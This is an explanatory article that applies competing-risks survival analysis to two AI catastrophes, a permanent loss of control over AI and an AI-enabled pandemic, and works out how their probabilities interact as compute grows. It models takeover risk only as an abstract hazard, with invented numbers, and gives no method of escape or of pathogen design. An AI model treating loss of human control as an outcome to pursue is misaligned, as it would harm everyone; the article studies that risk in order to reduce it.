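# Conditional probabilities of catastrophe when hazard rates compete and grow with compute

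## Hazard rates and what "one catastrophe given another" can mean

The conditional probability of one catastrophe given another is the chance that the one happens, supposing that the other does. Such probabilities matter in studying AI risk because advanced AI could cause more than one kind of disaster. People might permanently lose control of an AI system, or somebody might use one to design a pathogen. Either disaster could delay or prevent the other. A pandemic bad enough to close chip factories and data centres would postpone any loss of control, perhaps indefinitely, and a system that had already seized control might leave nobody able to start a pandemic. Both dangers also plausibly grow with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, so a forecast of one cannot simply hold the other fixed.

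To answer "how likely is A, given B?", a forecaster therefore needs to know which order of events is meant, what the deadline is, and how B affects the chance of A once B has happened. The standard mathematics for this comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics about how long things take to happen, and specifically from the study of competing risks. Medical statisticians use it for patients who can die of several diseases, and reliability engineers use it for machines that can break in several ways.

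### From a hazard rate to a probability

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, define it as the probability that the event happens in a short interval after time t, given that it has not happened before t, divided by the length of the interval, in the limit as that length shrinks to zero. Because a hazard is a rate, it has a unit, and 1 percent a month is the same hazard as 12 percent a year. It can also exceed 1. An event with a constant hazard of 2 per year takes six months to happen on average.

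Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. At 1 percent a month, a year accumulates 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. That is not yet the probability of the event, because the hazard of the later months applies only if the earlier months passed quietly. To get the probability, work out the chance of escaping. It is 0.99 for one month and 0.99 to the twelfth power for the year, which is 0.886. Cutting the year into ever finer slices moves this product slightly, to e^(−0.12) = 0.887, where e is the constant 2.718... The event therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.887, or about 11 percent. The same reasoning works for any hazard rate:

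survival probability = e^(−H)

probability that the event has happened = 1 − e^(−H)

The correction hardly matters when the cumulative hazard H is small. An H of 0.12, for example, means a probability of 11.3 percent. The correction matters a great deal when H is large, because H has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. An H of 1.8 means a probability of 83 percent.

The probability of a catastrophe by the end of a period depends only on the total hazard accumulated over that period. A hazard that stays at 1 percent a month for a year and one that rises evenly from zero to 2 percent a month over the year both accumulate to 0.12, so both give a probability of 11 percent. The method is therefore useful for hazards that change as AI systems improve, because the analyst needs only the area under the hazard curve.

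### Which catastrophe comes first

Now let catastrophe A be a permanent loss of control over AI, and let catastrophe B be a pandemic that ends AI development. Suppose whichever happens first prevents the other or makes it irrelevant, so A and B are competing events. Let h_A(t) be the chance per unit of time that A happens at t, given that neither has happened yet, and define h_B(t) likewise. Their cumulative hazards are H_A(t) and H_B(t).

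For A to come first, and to come in some short slice of time around u, two things must be true. The world must have reached u with neither event behind it, which has probability e^(−[H_A(u) + H_B(u)]). Then A must strike in that slice, which has probability h_A(u) times the length of the slice. Multiply the two and add up all the slices from now until t:

P(A first, by time t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_A(u) · e^(−[H_A(u) + H_B(u)]) du

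Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence of A. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) cites a 1975 paper by Tsiatis and the textbook by Kalbfleisch and Prentice for the formula. The formula for A includes B's hazard, so A's hazard alone is not enough to compute the chance that A comes first.

With constant hazards the integral has a simple solution:

P(A first, by time t) = h_A / (h_A + h_B) × (1 − e^(−(h_A + h_B)t))

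Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, suggest picturing this as a simulation in two steps. The first step draws the time of the first event, using the sum of the hazards. The second draws which event it was, with A's chance equal to A's hazard at that time divided by the sum.

The rest of this section uses invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates. Suppose A's hazard is 1 percent a month and B's is 2 percent. Over five years, the cumulative hazards are 0.6 and 1.2, which sum to 1.8. The chance that neither catastrophe has happened by then is e^(−1.8), or 16.5 percent. The remaining 83.5 percent is split between A and B in proportion to their hazards, one third to two thirds, so A comes first with probability 27.8 percent and B with probability 55.6 percent.

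A forecaster who ignored B would compute 1 − e^(−0.6) for A and get 45 percent. This is too high because it counts A's hazard even in months after B has occurred, when A can no longer happen. The same calculation for B gives 70 percent, and the two add up to 115 percent, which is impossible because only one of the events can occur.

Medical researchers often make this mistake, usually by treating patients who die of something else as if they had dropped out of the study. Allignol and colleagues cite a review of 125 randomised cancer trials, of which 27 measured the time until the disease progressed; only 5 of the 125 took competing endpoints into account. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives an example of 100 hypothetical patients over six years, of whom 30 relapse and 40 die without relapsing. The real risk of relapse is 30 percent. If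 all the deaths come first, only 60 patients remain when the relapses begin, and the mistaken method gives 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. If all the relapses come first, it gives 30 percent, which is correct. The size of the overstatement therefore depends on the order of events as well as on how common the competing event is. For catastrophes, this means that B distorts a naive estimate of A's probability far more if B's hazard comes early than if it comes mostly after A's.

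The 45 percent can be read as the chance of A in a world without B only if we assume that removing B would leave A's hazard unchanged. Beyersmann and colleagues warn that a hazard of cardiovascular death estimated by setting other deaths aside does not describe a world where people can die only of heart disease. Similarly, a world in which nobody could use AI to make a pathogen might have strict restrictions on AI models, and those restrictions could also change the hazard of losing control.

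Competition between hazards can also make good policy look bad. Suppose a safety measure cuts A's hazard from 1 to 0.9 percent a month and B's from 2 to 1. The chance of getting through five years with neither catastrophe almost doubles, from 16.5 to 32 percent. But the chance that A happens first within those five years also rises, from 27.8 to 32.2 percent, because B is now less likely to happen before A. Allignol and colleagues describe the same effect in drug trials, where a treatment that lowers both hazards, but lowers the competing one more, can raise the incidence of the event doctors wanted to reduce.

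### Four questions inside "A given B"

The phrase "the probability of A given B" can stand for at least four questions:

- Given that one of the two has happened, was A the first?
- Given that B happens by some date, does A happen by that date?
- Given that B happens, does A happen before it?
- Given that B has happened, does A happen afterwards?

The answers depend on how each catastrophe affects the other, so the table gives three cases. In the first, each catastrophe prevents the other. In the second, A prevents B, but B is survivable and leaves A's hazard unchanged. In the third, neither affects the other. The hazards are still 1 and 2 percent a month.

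| Question | Each prevents the other | Only A prevents B | Neither affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A came first, given that at least one has happened | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A within five years, given B within the same five years | 0% | 31% | 45% |
| A before B, given that B happens within five years | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| A in the five years after B, given that B came first | 0% | 45% | 45% |

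The top row shows the cause share, which is the probability that a particular cause was responsible, given that one of the competing events has occurred. It is 1/(1 + 2) whatever happens afterwards, because it concerns only the first event. It is the only row with the same value in all three worlds.

In the second row, 45 percent is the unconditional chance of A, which learning about B doesn't change if neither event affects the other. The 31 percent applies when B can occur only if A has not yet occurred. In that case, the chance of B within five years is 55.6 percent, and the chance that B occurs and A follows within that time is 17.3 percent. Dividing 17.3 by 55.6 gives 31 percent. This is lower than 45 percent, even though B does not make A less likely, because if B happened, A had not happened before it and has only the rest of the five years in which to occur.

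The zeros for "A before B" arise where A prevents B, because B can then happen only if A did not come first. Where neither affects the other, B has a 69.9 percent chance of occurring within five years, and A comes first in 14.2 of those 69.9 percentage points, so the conditional probability is 20 percent. Without the five-year limit it rises to 33 percent, the same as the cause share, which makes the two easy to confuse. They agree only because B is certain to happen eventually with unlimited time and constant hazards, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

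The probability of "A after B" depends on the hazard of A once B has happened, which the two original hazards do not determine. The table assumes that it stays at 1 percent a month. If the shock of B led governments to adopt safeguards that halved it, the chance of A in the following five years would be 26 percent. If B ruined institutions and doubled it, the chance would be 70 percent. A competing-risks model stops at the first event, so it cannot provide this hazard. Medical statisticians use an illness-death model instead, which *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* presents alongside the competing-risks model. In an illness-death model, a person can go from health to illness and from illness to death, each step with its own hazard, or straight from health to death. The illness corresponds to an AI disaster that society survives.

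Some clinicians use the term "competing risk" more broadly. *Critical illness-related corticosteroid insufficiency during difficult weaning from mechanical ventilation*, a study of patients coming off ventilators, defines it as an event that either precludes another or fundamentally alters its probability. The narrower meaning, an event that precludes another, is safer for catastrophes because the two kinds of event require different models.

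### What independence means here

The 45 percent figure for two catastrophes that don't affect each other assumes that the two causes are independent given their hazards. This means that once we specify both hazards over time, knowing whether B has happened doesn't change the probability that A will.

Two catastrophes, A and B, can be statistically dependent even if neither affects the other. For example, suppose nobody knows how fast compute will grow, and two futures are equally likely. In the fast one, the monthly hazards are 2 percent for A and 4 percent for B; in the slow one, they are 0.5 and 1 percent. The chance of A within a year, averaged over the two futures, is 13.6 percent. Given that B happens within that year, it is 17.8 percent, because B is evidence for the fast future, where A is more likely. A forecaster who has seen one AI disaster may therefore have good reason to expect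 another, even if the first did not help cause the second.

The first-event formula does not need the independence assumption, because h_A and h_B already describe the chances in a world where neither event has occurred. *A Novel Chronic Disease Policy Model* (2010) also cites a general result that a suitable set of independent competing hazards can reproduce any set of dependent ones. Assuming independence therefore does not change the cause share. The assumption does matter for how likely A would have been without B, or how likely A is after B, and a record of first events alone cannot test it.

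### Three senses of "time-independent"

Estimates of catastrophic risk can be time-independent in three senses, and a claim true in one sense may be false in another.

A constant hazard is a hazard rate that never changes, such as 1 percent a month. The probability that the event has happened still rises over time, to 11 percent after one year and 45 percent after five.

An analyst might multiply the chance that someone builds a dangerous system by the chance that it escapes control and the chance that the escape ends in catastrophe. If the model has no dates, the product is a probability but doesn't give a hazard rate. Converting it into one requires deciding what period the probability covers and how the risk is spread over that period.

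If a first event happens at time t, the chance that it was A is h_A(t) divided by h_A(t) + h_B(t). This chance, A's cause share, depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. If the ratio stays fixed, so does the share, even if both hazards are a thousand times higher in one decade than in the one before. Statisticians call such hazards proportional. The share is then the same among events at a given date, among all events up to that date and among those still to come. Two constant hazards are always proportional. If A's hazard is constant while B's grows, A's share shrinks year by year.

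Kochar and Proschan (1991), in *Independence of Time and Cause of Failure*, proved that the time and identity of the first failure are independent if and only if the hazards are proportional to each other, even when the components' lifetimes depend on one another. Kella (2022), in *On independence of time and cause*, traces earlier versions of the theorem for independent causes and extends it to cases where both causes can occur at the same instant.

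In real systems, two hazards do not always keep a fixed ratio. Dewan and Kulathinal (2007), in *On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure*, reanalysed data on 37 switches that had each failed in one of two ways. Their main test rejected the hypothesis that time and cause were independent: a switch that had already lasted a while was more likely than a new one to fail in one particular way. The sample is small, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes to test, because there is only one world. A modeller who assumes that two AI hazards keep a fixed ratio therefore has to argue for it. The assumption does allow the hazards to grow. Vila and Almeida (2026), in *Characterizations of independence between order statistics and rank indicators*, list families of hazards that satisfy it, including hazards that both grow exponentially at the same rate.

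## Two hazards that rise with compute in the same proportion

Constant hazards keep the arithmetic easy, but few people expect the dangers of AI to stand still while the computing power behind it multiplies. The simplest model with growing hazards makes both grow by the same factor. Keep A for the loss of control and B for the pandemic that ends AI development, and write C(t) for compute at time t. Then:

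h_A(t) = a · g(C(t))

h_B(t) = b · g(C(t))

The function g describes how the hazards rise with compute. It might be compute itself, so that doubling compute doubles each hazard, or the square root of compute, or a curve with no simple formula. The model requires only that g be the same for both hazards. If we scale g to equal 1 at today's compute, then a and b are today's two hazard rates. The formulas below follow from the competing-risks formula in the previous section, and the values of a and b are invented.

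### Why the date cancels

Adding up g over time gives the exposure, G:

G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ g(C(u)) du

The unit of exposure is one year at today's level of danger. If compute never grows, the exposure over three calendar years is 3. If compute quadruples every year and the hazard is proportional to it, the exposure over three years is (4³ − 1)/ln 4 ≈ 45.4, about as much danger as 45 years at today's compute.

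The two cumulative hazards are now aG and bG. Putting them into the formula for the chance that A comes first gives:

P(A first, by time t) = ∫₀ᵗ a · g(C(u)) · e^(−(a+b)G(u)) du

During a short slice of time du, exposure rises by g(C(u)) du, which is exactly the factor standing inside the integral. So we can stop counting in time and count in exposure instead, with x running from 0 up to G:

P(A first, by time t) = ∫₀ᴳ a · e^(−(a+b)x) dx = a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)G))

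This is the constant-hazard formula with G in place of t. If we measure time on a clock that speeds up as compute grows, both hazards are constant, and everything true of constant hazards applies.

The same steps for B give b/(a+b) times the same bracket. The bracket, 1 − e^(−(a+b)G), is the probability that at least one of the two has happened. Dividing A's probability by it leaves the cause share:

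P(A was first, given that A or B has happened) = a/(a+b)

The date, the amount of compute, its growth rate and the shape of g all entered through G, and G has dropped out. A forecaster who wants only the cause share therefore doesn't need to predict how fast companies will build data centres. The only remaining input is the ratio of the two hazards, which is still hard to estimate.

If a = 2 percent a year and b = 1 percent a year at today's compute, then with constant compute the total cumulative hazard over three years is 0.03 × 3 = 0.09, and the chance of either catastrophe is 8.6 percent. A accounts for 5.7 percentage points of this and B for 2.9. If compute quadruples yearly and hazard is proportional to it, the total cumulative hazard is 0.03 × 45.4 = 1.36, and the chance of either catastrophe is 74.4 percent, with A accounting for 49.6 points and B for 24.8. The chance of either catastrophe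 is almost nine times as large, but the split between A and B is still two to one.

Anything that changes both hazards by the same factor belongs in g, even if it has nothing to do with compute. Safety research that halved both hazard rates would halve the exposure and leave A's share unchanged. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, the three-year total would fall from 74.4 to 26.1 percent, and A would still account for two thirds of it. The share changes only when something affects the two hazards by different factors. If better screening of synthetic DNA orders halved b, for example, A's share would rise from 67 to 80 percent.

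Slower growth means less risk over a fixed number of years, but more risk if the window closes at a fixed level of compute. Suppose it closes when compute reaches 64 times today's level. If compute quadruples every year, this takes three years and the total risk is again 74.4 percent. If compute doubles every year, it takes six years, the exposure is 63/ln 2 = 90.9, and the total risk rises to 93.5 percent, because the world spends longer at every level of compute. The cause share is two thirds in both cases.

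Uncertainty about future compute does not change type A's share of first catastrophes either, provided that a/b is the same in every future the forecaster considers. The share is two thirds whether compute triples or quintuples, so it is also two thirds when the forecaster averages over both possibilities.

Sreedevi, Sudheesh and Dewan (2021), in *A Non-Parametric Test for Independence of Time to Failure and Cause*, state the same link between proportional hazards and a steady share for each cause when events are recorded in whole periods, such as years. They also built a test for whether the share drifts. In simulations with 100 failures and a mild drift, the test detected the drift only about half the time. Even with a hundred catastrophes on record, we could therefore easily miss a mild change in the ratio between their causes.

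### From one probability to the other

Now suppose that neither catastrophe prevents the other or changes its hazard. Each then has its own probability by time t:

P(A) = 1 − e^(−aG)

P(B) = 1 − e^(−bG)

A forecaster might have an estimate of P(B) and a view about how much more dangerous A is, but no idea of G. That is enough. The second line says that e^(−bG) = 1 − P(B). Raising both sides to the power a/b turns the left side into e^(−aG), which is the chance of escaping A. So:

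P(A) = 1 − (1 − P(B))^(a/b)

If B has a probability of 10 percent and A's hazard is three times B's, the chance of escaping A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so P(A) is 27.1 percent. Tripling B's probability would give 30 percent. The difference is small here but grows quickly as P(B) rises. When P(B) is 1 percent, P(A) is 2.97 percent, close to the 3 percent that tripling gives. When P(B) is 50 percent, P(A) is 87.5 percent, while tripling gives an impossible 150 percent.

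The error is just as easy to make in the other direction. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, uses a 75 percent probability of irreversibly losing control over AI during a full-speed "takeoff period", a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. That is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. The figure belongs to an illustrative scenario and is very high, which makes the curvature easy to see. If some other AI catastrophe had one third of that hazard at every moment, its probability would be 1 − 0.25^(1/3), or 37 percent, rather than the 25 percent obtained by dividing 75 by three.

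If the loss of control and the other catastrophe exclude each other, the probability of the latter falls below 37 percent. The total cumulative hazard is 1.386 + 0.462 = 1.848, so the probability that one of them happens is 84.3 percent. The loss of control comes first in three quarters of those cases, which gives it an overall probability of 63.2 percent and the other catastrophe 21.1 percent.

The relation can also be turned around to get a cause share from two standalone forecasts for the same period:

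a/b = ln(1 − P(A)) / ln(1 − P(B))

For forecasts of 50 percent for A and 20 percent for B, the ratio of the hazards is 0.693/0.223 = 3.1, so A's cause share is 76 percent. Comparing the probabilities directly gives 50/70, or 71 percent. This shortcut is accurate enough when both probabilities are small.

The relation can fail in three ways. The forecasts might cover different periods, in which case there is no common G to eliminate. The two causes might be dependent, in which case e^(−H) no longer gives the chance of avoiding one cause if the others were absent, as *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) shows. The forecaster might also be averaging over several possible values of G. The relation holds for each value but not for the averages, where it overstates the probability of the more hazardous event. Someone who averages over fast and slow compute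 growth should therefore apply the relation within each scenario before averaging.

### What "compute" means, and how fast it grows

The cause share doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, but the total risk depends on it heavily. Compute has several meanings, with different growth rates. It can mean the computation used in the largest training runs, the stock of AI chips installed worldwide or at one company, or all the computation that AI systems have ever done.

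Training runs have grown fastest. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

The stock has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that worldwide capacity from AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It finds similar growth in the capacity of the largest single data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Individual companies can grow faster for a while. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly the fourfold annual growth in the example above.

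New chips add to the stock of computing power, and their growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also finds some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

The table applies each rate to the invented hazards of 2 and 1 percent a year, with hazard proportional to the measure in question.

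| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Doubling time | Either catastrophe within three years | A first within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1× | none | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 38.0% | 25.4% |
| Installed stock worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 58.4% | 39.0% |
| OpenAI's capacity, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 6 months | 74.4% | 49.6% |
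| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 90.1% | 60.1% |

All of these are measurements of the same industry in the same few years, but the total risk ranges from 38 to 90 percent depending on which measure of compute the modeller picks. A's share of the risk is two thirds in every row. Anyone who reports a total risk from a model like this should therefore say which measure it uses. This isn't necessary when reporting only a share, as long as both hazards use the same measure.

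Errors in the level of compute matter much less than errors in its growth. Because a and b are the hazards at today's compute, whatever its level, an estimate that is too high by the same factor every year doesn't change the probabilities. Estimates of the level are uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the capacity that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

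Chip counts also understate the growth in what the chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the hazard depends on how many agents are running, the 4.6-fold figure is the relevant one.

Two of the three meanings of compute turn out to be nearly interchangeable. Suppose that the installed stock K grows steadily at a continuous rate r, so that K(t) = K₀e^(rt), and that owners run a constant fraction of it. Counting from zero at time 0, and measuring in years of full use, cumulative use U is:

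U(t) = K₀(e^(rt) − 1)/r

Divide by the stock:

U(t)/K(t) = (1 − e^(−rt))/r

The term e^(−rt) soon becomes negligible, and the ratio of cumulative use to stock settles at 1/r. If the stock quadruples every year, r is 1.386, so all past computation adds up to about 0.72 years of work by the chips now installed. The ratio reaches 75 percent of its final value after one year, 94 percent after two and 98 percent after three. So if the hazard of losing control were proportional to the stock and the hazard of a pandemic were proportional to cumulative use, the ratio of the two hazards would soon be almost constant, and so would the share of catastrophes due to each cause.

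The ratio of cumulative use to stock stays constant only while growth is steady. If growth slowed from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the ratio would gradually rise from 0.72 to 1.09 years and then settle there. The ratio of stock to chip sales has already shifted in a similar way. The stock is the sum of past chip sales, so it grew faster than sales for a time after the surge of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew by a factor of 2.7.

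Training runs do not fit this pattern. They grow 5-fold a year while the stock grows 3.3-fold, so their ratio to the stock rises by half every year. A hazard tied to the largest run would therefore grow faster than one tied to the stock.

### From 50 percent to 99 percent

If hazard is proportional to compute, and compute grows exponentially, danger arrives rather suddenly. A commenter makes this argument in *What's a good probability distribution family*, an online forum thread about forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The commenter assumes that Moore's law holds and that the coefficient relating AI risk to available compute is unknown, and concludes that once the cumulative risk reaches 50 percent, 99 percent is "very near".

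When compute has been growing exponentially for a long time, the cumulative hazard H grows at the same rate as compute, for the same reason that cumulative use does. A probability of 50 percent requires H = ln 2 = 0.693, and 99 percent requires H = ln 100 = 4.605. H therefore has to grow by a factor of 6.64, which takes 2.73 doublings. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models an international pause in AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that pace, the probability rises from 50 to 99 percent in about 16 months.

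The unknown coefficient has no effect on this gap and little effect on the dates. A hazard ten times smaller than expected postpones both milestones by 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. This is the strong part of the argument. Forecasters who differ tenfold on how dangerous a unit of compute is, but agree on everything else, might differ by less than two years on when the risk reaches each milestone. The invented hazards from before follow the same pattern. If their combined rate starts at 3 percent a year and compute quadruples yearly, the total risk reaches 50 percent after 2.5 years and 99 percent after 3.9.

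The commenter first made a looser claim, that the probability of AGI is "growing exponentially", and estimated it at 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2035 and 99 percent by 2040. A reply correctly objects that a cumulative probability cannot grow exponentially forever, because it cannot exceed 1. Only a hazard can keep growing that way, since it has no such limit.

The reply then suggests that the claim could be rescued by reading "probability" as (dP/dt)/P, the growth rate of the probability divided by the probability so far. The denominator should instead be 1 − P, the chance that the event has not yet happened, which gives the hazard, (dP/dt)/(1 − P). Even if (dP/dt)/P stayed constant, P would grow exponentially and pass 1, which was the original problem. The commenter's own remedy, switching to odds, is also unnecessary, since 1 − e^(−H) never exceeds 1.

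The commenter's three dates are consistent with a hazard that doubles every 22 months. They imply cumulative hazards of 0.105, 0.693 and 4.605, so the cumulative hazard doubles 2.72 times in the first five years and 2.73 times in the next five.

When hazards rise in proportion to compute, a cumulative probability takes 4.45 doublings to go from 10 to 90 percent, or about eight years at one doubling per 22 months. A forecast of 90 percent by 2040 would then put the 50 percent point in late 2036 or early 2037, so the event would most likely come before the 2040s begin. This would not lead to the commenter's conclusion that 10 percent and 90 percent for AI in 2040 are no different because either way the end comes in the 2040s. With compute doubling every six months, the two forecasts are only 2.2 years apart, and the conclusion is closer to being true.

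So the meaning of "very near" depends first on the growth rate used. Under the usual form of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the gap between 50 and 99 percent is five and a half years. It is two years at the growth rate of chip sales and 1.2 years at that of training runs.

The short time between 50 and 99 percent cumulative risk also depends on compute continuing to grow. With six-month doublings, the hazard when cumulative risk reaches 50 percent is 0.96 a year (the growth rate of 1.386 a year times the cumulative hazard of 0.693). If compute stopped growing then and the hazard stayed at that level, cumulative risk would take another 4.1 years to reach 99 percent, instead of 1.4.

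The reply also raises a more damaging problem, which is that nobody knows the growth rate. It recommends a mixture of exponentials with widely spread parameters, but a mixture of two is enough to show the effect. Suppose the risk starts at 3 percent a year in two equally likely futures, and compute doubles every six months in one and every two years in the other. The averaged risk reaches 50 percent after 3.2 years, mostly because of the fast future. It does not reach 99 percent until year 11, because the risk in the slow future has to get close to 99 percent too. The gap between 50 and 99 percent is therefore almost 8 years, compared with about 1.3 years in the fast future alone. The risk can rise sharply in every scenario and still rise very gradually in the forecast of somebody who cannot tell which scenario is true.

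In the forum model, hazard is proportional to compute. In Gan's model, it depends on how capable the leading AI systems are and how fast they are improving, and accumulated safety knowledge scales it down. During a pause, compute keeps doubling every six months while the hazard falls. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a year of safety research multiplies later hazards by 0.36. Applying that number to the forum model, which Gan does not do, gives a hazard that grows each year by a factor of 4 × 0.36, or about 1.4. The gap between 50 and 99 percent then increases from 1.4 years to 5.4. If safety research fully offset the growth in compute, the hazard would be constant.

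The forum thread also conflates the arrival of AGI with a catastrophe caused by it. It is reasonable to think that the hazard of arrival keeps climbing until AGI arrives, but a catastrophe may have only a limited period in which it can happen. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts hazard only during the takeoff period, on the assumption that the danger ends once developers have an AI system that outperforms top human experts and is still under control, because it could help align its successors. In that paper's scenario, the cumulative hazard stops at ln 4, so the probability of catastrophe reaches 75 percent and stays there however much compute people install afterwards.

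## Two hazards that rise with compute at different rates

Two hazards can rise with compute at different rates. The hazard of an engineered pandemic, for example, might depend both on how much knowledge of pathogens AI systems can supply and on how many people use them. If the hazard were proportional to the product of the two, and each grew in proportion to compute, doubling compute would quadruple the hazard. The hazard of losing control might depend on only one such quantity and only double. Nobody has measured either relationship, but the example shows how easily the ratio between two hazards, which was fixed in the previous section, could change with compute.

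The simplest model of unequal growth gives each hazard its own exponent:

h_A = a · C^α

h_B = b · C^β

C is compute as a multiple of today's, so a and b are today's hazard rates. A is still the loss of control and B the pandemic that ends AI development, and whichever comes first prevents the other. Doubling compute doubles a hazard with an exponent of 1, quadruples one with an exponent of 2, and raises one with an exponent of 0.5 by 41 percent.

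### Where the two hazards cross

If a catastrophe happens at a given moment, the odds that it is A rather than B are h_A/h_B. Dividing one hazard by the other and taking logarithms gives:

ln(h_A/h_B) = ln(a/b) + (α − β) · ln C

So the log-odds of A against B are a straight line in log compute, with slope α − β. If the exponents are equal, the line is flat and A's share never moves. If B's exponent is larger, the line slopes down, and the two hazards are equal when compute reaches:

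C* = (a/b)^(1/(β − α))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A's hazard starts at 2 percent a year with exponent 1, and B's at 0.2 percent with exponent 2. The odds today are 10 to 1 for A, so A has 91 percent of the total hazard. The slope is −1, so each doubling of compute halves the odds, and the hazards are equal at ten times today's compute. If compute quadruples every year, they become equal after ln 10/ln 4 = 1.66 years.

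| Years from now | Compute | A's hazard per year | B's hazard per year | A's share of the hazard at that moment | Either catastrophe by then | A's share of first catastrophes up to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2% | 0.2% | 91% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 4× | 8% | 3.2% | 71% | 5% | 80% |
| 1.66 | 10× | 20% | 20% | 50% | 18% | 65% |
| 2 | 16× | 32% | 51% | 38% | 33% | 56% |
| 3 | 64× | 128% | 819% | 14% | 98% | 36% |

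The crossing point is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. If B's exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, the hazards would be equal at 100 times today's compute, after 3.3 years. If it were 1.1, they would be equal at ten billion times today's compute, after almost 17 years, and A would almost certainly have happened long before then.

As before, starting levels matter less than growth rates. Doubling *a* would delay the crossing by only six months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about forecasts of the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

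### Which catastrophe comes first overall

A accounts for most of the total hazard today and half of it after 1.66 years, but it comes first in only 35 percent of cases. A's share of the hazard at a given moment is the probability that A is the cause if the first catastrophe happens at that moment. The overall probability that A comes first is the average of these shares, each weighted by the chance that the first catastrophe happens then.

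There is an 18 percent chance that the first catastrophe happens before the hazards cross and an 82 percent chance that it happens afterward, when B's hazard is larger and the gap is widening. A accounts for 65 percent of first catastrophes before the crossing and 28 percent of those after it, or 35 percent overall.

The last column of the table approaches this figure as the deadline gets later. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021), a comparison of competing-risks and multi-state models, gives the general rule that, with unlimited time, the cumulative incidence of a cause equals the overall probability of failing from it.

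The pace of compute growth now matters too. If compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, the hazards still cross at ten times today's compute, but reaching that level takes 3.3 years. A is the larger hazard for longer, and the chance that one of the catastrophes happens before the crossing rises from 18 to 33 percent. A then comes first in 44 percent of cases. With growth of only 10 percent a year, it would come first in 72 percent.

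A's share therefore depends on how compute is measured, unlike when the exponents were equal. A comes first in 41 percent of cases if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, and in 33 percent if it grows 5-fold a year, the rate for the largest training runs.

A safety measure that halves both hazards also changes the split. If compute doubles yearly, halving a and b lowers A's share from 44 to 35 percent, because the world is more likely to survive into the range where B dominates. The original example also gives 35 percent, because the split depends only on the ratio of the hazards to the continuous growth rate. Halving both hazards therefore has the same effect as doubling that rate, which is what happens when compute quadruples each year instead of doubling.

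### A formula when one exponent is twice the other

The 35 percent comes from an integral with an exact solution. Let compute grow exponentially at a continuous rate r, so that C = e^(rt), and take α = 1 and β = 2. The cumulative hazards up to the point where compute reaches C are:

H_A = (a/r)(C − 1)

H_B = (b/2r)(C² − 1)

Putting these into the first-event formula and integrating over compute instead of time, with dt = dC/(rC), gives:

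P(A first) = (a/r) ∫₁^∞ e^(−(a/r)(C − 1) − (b/2r)(C² − 1)) dC

The exponent is quadratic in C, so the curve under the integral is part of a bell curve. Completing the square gives:

P(A first) = √π · a/√(2br) · e^(z²) · erfc(z), where z = (a + b)/√(2br)

The complementary error function, erfc(z), is the area under e^(−y²) to the right of z, multiplied by 2/√π. Most spreadsheets include it. In the example, r is ln 4 = 1.386, √(2br) is 0.0745 and z is 0.295. The four factors are then 1.772, 0.269, 1.091 and 0.676, and their product is 0.351.

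The same formula works whenever β = 2α if αr replaces r. For a deadline at which compute has reached C, erf(z_C) − erf(z) replaces erfc(z), where erf is 1 − erfc and z_C = (a + b·C^α)/√(2bαr). If α = 2β instead, the formula with the labels swapped gives the probability of B, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of A.

Most other ratios of exponents require numerical integration, as do most cases in which compute growth speeds up or slows down. This is easy in a spreadsheet with one row per week. Each row calculates the two hazards at that week's compute, splits that week's chance of a catastrophe between A and B in proportion to their hazards, and carries the probability that neither has happened yet into the next row. The rows have to continue until that probability is close to zero, or until the deadline.

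### Other curves from the same starting hazards

A power law, C^α, is only one way to relate hazard to compute. In the table, the curve for B varies, while A's hazard is 2 percent a year and proportional to compute in every row but the last.

| B's hazard | Where B's hazard exceeds A's | A first, compute quadruples yearly | A first, compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 2 throughout | Above 10× | 35% | 44% |
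| Exponent 2, but zero below 10× | Above 10× | 37% | 49% |
| Exponent 2, but zero below 100× | Above 100× | 78% | 95% |
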